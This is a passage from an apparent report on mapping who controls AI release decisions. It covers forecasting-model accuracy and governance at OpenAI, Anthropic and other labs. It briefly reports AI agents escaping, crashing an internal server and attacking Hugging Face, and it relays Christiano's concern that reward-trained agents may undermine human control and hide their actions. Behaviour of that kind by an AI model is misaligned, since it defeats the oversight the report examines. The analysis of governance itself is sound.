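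The researchers interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials who had watched the negotiations from inside, for an average of 100 minutes each. Each expert identified the disputed issues in a proposal, placed the actors on a scale with the most extreme positions at 0 and 100, and scored how much each actor cared about each issue. Ideally the interview took place before the final decision, so that the expert couldn't adjust the positions to fit the result. A prediction's error is its distance from the actual outcome on that scale.

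| Method | Average error on 162 issues | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining with salience | 19.5 | Schneider, Finke and Bailer |
| Nash bargaining with equal influence | 21.0 | Schneider, Finke and Bailer |
| Weighted mean | 22.5 | Bueno de Mesquita |
| Bueno de Mesquita's newer model | 22.8 | Bueno de Mesquita |
| Nash bargaining weighted by voting power | 25.5 | Schneider, Finke and Bailer |
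| Median | 27.2 or 28.2 | Schneider, Finke and Bailer; Bueno de Mesquita |
| Bueno de Mesquita's original model | 30.2 | Bueno de Mesquita |

Bueno de Mesquita's figures in the table treat all the actors as equally influential. The simple weighted mean did about as well as his newer model and much better than his original one. But an average error of around 20 points is large. In the laboratory example, a forecast of 31 would be compatible with an outcome of 10 or 50, and the forecasts for the two approaches differ from the forecast for doing nothing by only about 8 points.

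The ranking also changes with the measure of success. The median was exactly right on 54 issues, and Nash bargaining with salience on 31. This is partly because 33 issues had only two possible outcomes, and the median always lands on a position that someone holds. A laboratory choosing between "launch" and "don't launch" presents the same problem, since a forecast between the two is bound to be wrong.

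According to *Evidence with insight*, the weighted mean did well because European governments try to avoid outvoting each other even when the rules allow it. Alliances change from issue to issue, so a government's opponent on one issue may be a useful ally on another. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that his models are poorly suited to this setting, since he designed them for conflicts in which people can coerce each other. He expected the 37 issues where the Union had no existing policy to fall back on to be more competitive. On those issues, his newer model had an average error of 16.9, against 19.4 for the weighted mean, though this is a modest lead on a small number of issues.

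Governments in the Council can't dismiss one another, but a laboratory's chief executive can usually dismiss the product head, so the mean is probably a better guide to a board of equals, or to founders who need each other, than to a chief executive and their staff. The European data also leave out proposals that the Commission withdrew or that were still unsettled when the study ended. The equivalent at a laboratory would be quietly cancelled launches, which an advocate would particularly want to understand.

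The tests leave it unclear whether caring more about an issue helps an actor. In the weighted mean, higher salience brings an actor a better result. Schneider, Finke and Bailer conclude the opposite from their best-performing model, which fits the older idea that an eager negotiator has to concede more. If they are right, an advocate who makes the committee anxious for a quick settlement could weaken the committee. It is safer to get the committee to prepare thoroughly without making it impatient.

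Arregui and colleagues noted in 2004 that earlier tests of such models had compared only predicted and actual outcomes, not the shifts in individual positions that supposedly produced them. A model can get the outcome about right while being wrong about who moved whom, which matters to anyone using it to choose whom to lobby.

### The CIA record

Bueno de Mesquita's original model has a much better reputation than these results suggest. He cites Stanley Feder's evaluations of the model's use at the CIA, which he says show that it was accurate about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. He concedes that it's unclear what that figure means, because most of the reported assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured.

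The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected that the government analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green left out half of Feder's comparison. Both the model and the analysts got the direction right about 90% of the time, but the model hit the "bull's eye" in about 60% of cases and the analysts half as often. Feder also reported that the model was right when the two disagreed.

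The reply answers Green's particular complaint, but outsiders can't check much of the record behind it. They would need the model, the cases, the original inputs, the dates of the forecasts and a rule for what counts as a bull's eye. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, Australian defence researchers, found no clear account of the model in the open literature and had to piece it together from scattered publications (*Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, 2011). The European figures deserve more weight because other researchers can recalculate them.

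Still, the CIA comparison suggests how to interview former employees. Bueno de Mesquita argues that experts know many facts but have no reliable method for forecasting from them. An advocate might therefore ask a former safety researcher what each executive wanted from the last launch and how much time they gave it, rather than whether the next launch will slip.

### How errors in the inputs carry through

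The answers to those questions will contain mistakes, which affect the two formulas' forecasts differently. Under the weighted mean, an error in someone's position changes the forecast in proportion to their share of the total weight. The chief executive has 40% of the weight, so placing them 10 points too low makes the forecast 4 points too low. The same mistake about the committee makes it 1.2 points too low. Under the median, the mistake about the chief executive makes the forecast the full 10 points too low, and the mistake about the committee doesn't change it.

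An error in estimating someone's influence or salience changes the mean more when that person's position is far from it. If the safety head's influence is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the mean rises from 31.2 to 35.2. If the chief executive's is 0.8 instead of 1.0, an error of the same size, the mean rises only to 32.2.

Such errors usually leave the median unchanged, but even a small one can make it jump. Suppose the committee's salience has risen to 0.9. The median is then 20 if the safety head's influence is 0.78 and 70 if it is 0.80, while the mean moves only from 43.6 to 43.8. No former employee can estimate a colleague's influence that precisely, so a mapmaker should check how close the weights are to such a jump before trusting a median.

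Independent errors partly cancel in an average. If each of the five positions in the example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, the error in the mean has a standard deviation of about 4. But if all five positions come from one person who thinks the whole company is 10 points more reckless than it is, the forecast is wrong by the full 10 points.

In *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, Slapin argues that this cancelling may have biased the European tests in favour of models that predict averages. He simulated 150 issues on which one actor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another. If the second actor wants 30 and the current policy is 0, the first can demand up to 60, because the second likes 60 and 0 equally. A 5-point error in the second actor's position therefore becomes a 10-point error in the forecast. Slapin then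 added random errors to the data and compared this model, which was true by construction, with Nash bargaining. When the errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, the true model predicted better in 77% of runs. At 8 points, it did so in less than 2%.

Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) reply in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* that Slapin's results depend on an unrealistic assumption about measurement errors, and they defend the earlier finding in favour of bargaining models. Even if they are right about the European Union, it would be unwise to ignore a veto at a laboratory just because averages predicted the Union's laws well.

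Leaving out an input can reduce a model's accuracy as much as getting one wrong. Bueno de Mesquita had estimates of resolve for only nine European issues. His newer model's average error on those issues was 8.9 points, but it rose to about 22 when he set everyone's resolve to 50. An outsider would find it very hard to estimate an executive's resolve, partly because, as Bueno de Mesquita notes, a show of firmness can be a bluff.

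He handles uncertain inputs by varying them many times and reporting the range of forecasts. An advocate can vary the inputs by hand and check whether the choice of whom to approach changes. In the example, halving both changes, so that the committee's salience reaches only 0.6 and the chief executive moves only to 30, gives means of 35.4 and 35.2, which is still a tie. A mistake about the decision rule is more serious. Someone who uses the weighted mean and doesn't know that the committee will veto anything below 60 would be wrong by at least 29 points, even if every number in the table were correct.

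## Official documents: who decides at OpenAI

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on a release, and a committee of directors can stop it. The chief executive's authority comes from the company's safety framework, while the committee's power comes mainly from agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. Under the new structure, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) that builds and sells the models.

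### From test results to a launch

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

After training a new model, OpenAI staff first have to establish whether the framework covers it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents for internal use that substantially advance what such systems can do. It can apply again to an existing model, for instance when OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides unclear cases.

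Staff then run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study in biology. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards block each route, how well they work and what risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release or ask for more evidence. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or different release conditions.

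The SAG is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so an outsider seeking its support will probably do better asking for a specific limit on access than for an open-ended delay.

These recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". A single person therefore accepts the remaining risk and decides whether to launch. For each launch, anyone mapping stakeholders needs to find out whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the decision himself or delegated it.

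Leadership may make that decision without the SAG's advice, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, the SAG therefore has no formal authority over a launch. Its rulings earlier in the process may matter more. If it decides that the framework doesn't cover an update, nobody has to write a report on it, and the chief executive may never hear that coverage was in question.

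Other people have limited access to this process. The SAG may ask independent experts for opinions, which it then reviews with the other evidence. An advocate who can't reach the SAG might still know an expert it consults. Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details.

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees all this. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board can reverse them. The October 2025 agreements gave the committee more power, but OpenAI had not updated the framework to match by September 2026.

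### How the frameworks changed

The first version, which OpenAI (2023) issued as a beta that December, created the SAG and a Preparedness team and made deployment and further development depend on a model's risk level. In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in operations, and moved persuasion from the framework to other policies.

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A release decision at another laboratory can therefore affect one at OpenAI, which a map covering only OpenAI's staff would omit.

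As with a launch, the SAG reviews any proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. The chief executive can therefore change the thresholds as well as apply them, unless the board intervenes.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The two documents differ in ways that affect what an advocate can ask for.

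| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of people | Left to other policies | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents | Covered only in some cases |
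| Most dangerous level of capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt development |
| The SAG's role | Judges thresholds and safeguards, and recommends | Its recommendations inform a written justification |

Not For Private Gain (2026), a September assessment by lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document does impose weaker duties, but it also covers smaller disasters and a kind of harm that the older one leaves out.

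More importantly, they argue that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce. An advocate who wants a promise to last could ask OpenAI to copy it into the Frontier Governance Framework. The people to approach would include OpenAI's legal staff, who oversee updates to that document and determine which ones it needs. Safety advocates might easily overlook them. The SAG, several senior officers and executive leadership can propose updates. The SSC sees material changes, as does the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

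OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite in August, after a new model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of the existing text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI then classed Astra as Critical without having updated the framework.

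In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a late September 2026 post that sets out part of its new approach, OpenAI argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It says it is still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would create a formal checkpoint during training, which a stakeholder map based on the 2025 framework shows only in special cases.

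OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the SSC may oversee them. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every covered deployment. The word "may" could mean that the SAG's review is now optional, or it could be loose wording in a post that covers many more decisions than the SAG ever handled. Someone planning to approach the SAG about a launch should first ask which decisions must go to it.

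### The agreements with the attorneys general

California recorded its terms in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Together, the two documents contain 20 commitments, several of which change who can decide what.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Suppose the directors are discussing a month of extra tests that would lose the company a large contract. If this is a safety question, the loss to shareholders must not affect their votes. The directors also may not consider an advocate's argument that an unsafe launch would hurt the share price.

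Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The rule also applies only to directors, but most of the people who shape a release are ordinary staff.

The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe meetings of the company's board. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Anyone who read only the 2025 framework would underestimate the committee's power.

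Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. That could be right, depending on a contract that OpenAI has not published. *Not For Private Gain* describes both a power to halt releases and a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. If the committee can only halt releases, a launch goes ahead unless the committee acts, whereas if it must approve each launch, OpenAI has to wait for its approval.

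A busy committee could therefore delay a launch by not acting, but only if the launch needs its approval. In court testimony, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, mentioned a "final review" of models. This suggests that the committee routinely reviews launches, but it's still unclear what happens if the committee doesn't respond.

The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Removing them would probably be hard, because the two boards have almost the same members, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be removing themselves.

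The attorneys general also belong on the map. Leaders of the nonprofit and the company must meet regularly with their offices, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because his office is now OpenAI's opponent in court, OpenAI staff may be less willing to talk to an advocate who sends it information.

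### How well OpenAI has complied

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 commitments, presumed compliant with eight and potentially noncompliant with three. It gave the other four less definite ratings. These are the ones that bear most directly on release decisions:

| Commitment | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
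| The SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | No sign of a breach, but the contract is secret |
| Directors weigh only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff who work on oversight |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Nobody named yet; due in late October 2026 |
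| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | No report yet |

The lawyers regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so they are not neutral, but they credit OpenAI where they find evidence of compliance. "Presumed compliant" mostly means they saw no sign of a breach.

Their case on the mission-only rule is fairly weak. They note that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation in late June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company then resumed its cyber evaluations three days after agents crashed an internal server. These were serious misjudgements, but they don't show that any director put profit ahead of safety, because staff seem to have made them and people who cared only about the mission could have done the same.

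The concern about resources is stronger. The SSC's directors are part-time, oversee a company that runs huge numbers of agents, and may have no staff of their own. The lawyers also quote Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testifying that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases. A committee that depends on the company's managers for information will have trouble knowing when to use its power. An advocate might do more good by pressing for two full-time analysts for the SSC than by asking it to stop a particular launch.

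### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, with Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as its leaders. Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, and Fortune (2024) expected this to draw scrutiny. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. Altman has presumably left since, because the September 2026 assessment describes the committee as made up only of part-time directors.

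In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The announcement names Kolter as the committee's chair but doesn't list its other members. A careful stakeholder map would date the entries for Christiano and Kolter September 2026 and mark the older names as unconfirmed.

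Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he is probably the second nonprofit-only director the agreements require. If so, a rating in the lawyers' table went out of date the month they published it. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but asking him to raise OpenAI's models there would be pointless because he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

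Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He writes that AI companies may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that people permanently lose control of the resulting systems. He also worries that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and calls these figures subjective.

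He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He is joining because he believes OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly, and he wants outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify. He also lists steps a developer can take alone, such as slowing development when necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards.

His statement is much better evidence of his views than a guess based on his job title. A request for OpenAI to publish proof that a particular safeguard works would suit him well. But the statement was his first as a director, and it can't show how much the other members listen to him.

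### Safety staff

The official documents also assign work to teams that may no longer exist in the same form. Shortly before the board created the SSC, OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike both left that month. Fortune reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". A stakeholder map that relied on either of them to reach Altman would have needed revising as soon as they left.

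The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to Constantin, who reported the denial in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when OpenAI issued the denial.

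Both accounts put senior people in charge of the separate risks, and OpenAI doesn't dispute that these people work within existing teams. The disagreement may be partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. An advocate concerned about biological weapons should look for the person who leads that work. If the concern combines biology and hacking, Jain may be the first person responsible for both.

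A map drawn in May 2026 from the newest official documents would have needed several corrections by November:

| Entry in May | What changed | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | The person in the post announced their departure | July |
| Company's board | Two new directors joined, both also on the nonprofit's board | July |
| Preparedness team | OpenAI disputed a report that it had disbanded the team | August |
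| SSC | Christiano joined | September |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | November |
| California's attorney general | The state sued OpenAI | November |

The first and third of these directly affect the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI named the heads of safety systems and preparedness as people who can propose updates. By August, one of the two had announced a departure, and outsiders couldn't be sure that the other post still existed. The rules changed more slowly than the people who apply them, so anyone mapping stakeholders should probably recheck names every month and rules whenever OpenAI publishes a revision.

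### Whether the committee has ever overruled management

Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman is the best public evidence of how the SSC uses its power. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback.

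That is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but it doesn't establish that the committee has ever overruled anyone. Managers may have wanted to launch and given way because they knew the committee could force them to, or they may have had doubts of their own and welcomed the delay. The committee may also have asked only for delays it expected managers to accept.

The lawyers want OpenAI to publish the contract behind the approval right, the board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, and an account of when the SSC has used that authority. They also ask what the SSC knew about the agents' earlier escapes before the July attack. An advocate could ask Kolter a narrower question: whether, for each of the two delays, the chief executive had already approved the launch when the SSC asked for more time.

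## Official documents: who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic requires two people to approve the risk assessments behind its releases, whereas OpenAI leaves the decision to one. Anthropic has also published far more about its process than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so an outsider can map most of its formal decision-making but much less of theirs.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

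Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 as version 3.0. The rewrite dropped an earlier pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, most decisions start from a Risk Report, which covers how dangerous the company's models are, what safeguards they have, and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk.

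Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff, and usually some outside experts, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send the report, their decision and the staff's criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The Trust is a body of trustees outside management that elects most of the board.

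The board and the Trust must both approve the report if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that rivals' models create much of the same danger anyway.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who decides | Board's part | Trust's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Told afterwards | Told afterwards |
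| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Internal specialists | The same two, plus the board and the Trust | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Decides | Consulted |
| Choice of outside reviewer | Anthropic's staff | Trust | Consulted | Must approve |

Someone has to judge whether marginal risk plays a major role in a given report, and the officer decides how to interpret the policy. An executive who expected a difficult board meeting would therefore have a reason to argue that the risk is low in absolute terms. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but a director could guard against it by asking whether a report's conclusion would still hold without the comparisons to rivals.

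Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so many launches happen between them. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it judges that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days, so internal use can begin before any analysis appears. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

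For a more modest launch, the main check may be the officer's duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. An advocate should first find out whether Anthropic considers the model significantly more capable, because that judgment largely determines how much analysis anyone will write.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, receives reports of possible breaches and proposes changes to the policy. On paper, the officer can stop a release by withholding approval, so the post meets the test for formal authority set by Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a weaker position because it can only make recommendations.

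That authority is less certain because the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. If he still holds it, he is probably much harder to overrule than an ordinary employee, since the founders control most shareholder votes. Anyone making a stakeholder map should first confirm who holds the post.

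Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to at least match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the competitor uses a significantly better one and could copy it at a similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a release to do so. If an advocate can document such a safeguard, the officer already has a written reason to consider the request, which isn't true of a general appeal for more caution.

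### Outside review

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have required its board to approve models above a certain capability level. They think this would have had little downside. They also complain that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Even so, they came to view version 3.0 more favourably overall as they studied it, mainly because the Risk Reports make public some reasoning that other companies keep private.

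They were writing before April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, an outside review was required only if a report was heavily redacted and covered a "highly capable" model. As of July, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

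An outside review can't ordinarily delay a launch. The reviewers receive the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. For now, a critical review could embarrass the company or affect its next decision. Someone with access to a trustee might reasonably ask for a public review of one section, such as the one on internal use. The Trust can grant that request on its own, but it can't grant a month's delay.

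Staff see more than the public does. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted one. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the full version. This matters for interviews because a former employee who left this autumn may know less about the evidence behind a launch than one who left in the spring. Anthropic says its agreements with former staff will not stop them from raising safety concerns.

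### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale. The other four mostly keep control away from the people who buy that class.

The Trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders hold one Class F share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use it. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so public investors can't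 win a general vote that the founders oppose.

The founders' majority extends to electing the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Trust's share, in turn, has no economic value and generally doesn't vote on other matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and would have to rely on the directors they elect. If all seven directors voted and the other three supported him, all four of the Trust's choices would have to vote for dismissal. The Trust could remove a director who refused and elect another, but that would take time and make the conflict obvious. Directors also have legal duties to the company and don't take instructions from the trustees. The Trust therefore has little power over a launch next week, although it could change the company's leadership over several months.

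The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story on the October filing, identifies several people for the stakeholder map. Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the Trust. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

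The governance rules in Anthropic's July policy don't mention the committee or give it power to halt releases, although it sounds like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Until Anthropic publishes a rule granting that power, a map should list the two members as people who probably read the Risk Reports closely and can raise them with the other directors.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board, and this status exempts Anthropic from some of the usual rules on independence. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominations and governance committee. Most listed companies reserve that committee's work for independent directors. It is unclear how much the committee influences the Trust's four choices.

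### How the Trust could lose its power

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The listing has changed who those stockholders are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This fits with employees having a separate Class E share, which votes only on limited matters. The exact thresholds are worth copying from the company's charter, since a few percentage points could decide whether the founders need the votes of nearly all employees or only some of them.

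If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust would be least able to use its strongest power when it mattered most. If the trustees wanted to appoint directors who would dismiss the chief executive over a reckless launch, the founders might ask employees to help strip the Trust of its power before it could act. The trustees would presumably foresee this and act only if they expected many employees to side with them. An advocate who wants the Trust to be bolder may therefore need to know what employees think of it.

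Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Replacing a majority of seven directors would then normally take two annual elections. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. He thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, though new trustees could prove him wrong.

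Investors may still influence decisions without winning any votes. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost entirely for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it can pay next year's bills without relying on any particular launch, but it will need a great deal of revenue to meet the later commitments.

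Staff have a more personal interest in the share price. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A safety researcher might review a major launch shortly before being allowed to sell. This creates a conflict of interest, though it doesn't mean anyone has acted on one.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. If someone objects that shareholders would never tolerate a delay, an advocate can point out that they received this warning before buying their shares.

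### Google DeepMind and its parent company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet.

The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a response plan for review and approval by corporate bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically checks how staff are carrying out the framework. Google issued another version in September 2025, so these roles may have changed.

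The phrase "such as" is the main reason an outsider can't tell which of the three councils would have the last word on a given model. Two of them sit inside Google DeepMind, and the third belongs to Google as a whole. A model that will run inside Google Search also matters to product executives who don't work for Hassabis. If they disagreed with one of the councils, the dispute would presumably go to Pichai, so he belongs on the map even though the framework gives him no role by name.

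Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control the board that appoints Pichai. They own most of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. According to Alphabet's annual reports, together they hold slightly more than half of the votes, so other shareholders can't replace the board without the votes of at least one founder. Alphabet has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

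### Meta and xAI

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and reviewers from several disciplines examine the assessment where needed. A "leadership team" then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Meta did not name the team's members.

The missing names may matter less at Meta than elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive and chairs the board, and he held about 61% of the shareholder votes as of the company's 2025 proxy statement. Directors could in principle dismiss him, but he could then vote to replace them. Nobody else at Meta has formal authority that he couldn't eventually override, so a useful map would focus on who can persuade him and who prepares the choices he sees.

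The rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Elon Musk runs SpaceX and has voting control. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it intended to assign an owner to each major risk, but did not say it had done so.

xAI's record also gives reason to doubt that its documents predict its decisions. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, despite a promise to share evaluation results. The draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after the release.

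### How one study rated the frameworks

SaferAI, the research group that conducted that study, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, each from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. The criteria fall under four headings that count equally towards the total. Within each heading, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
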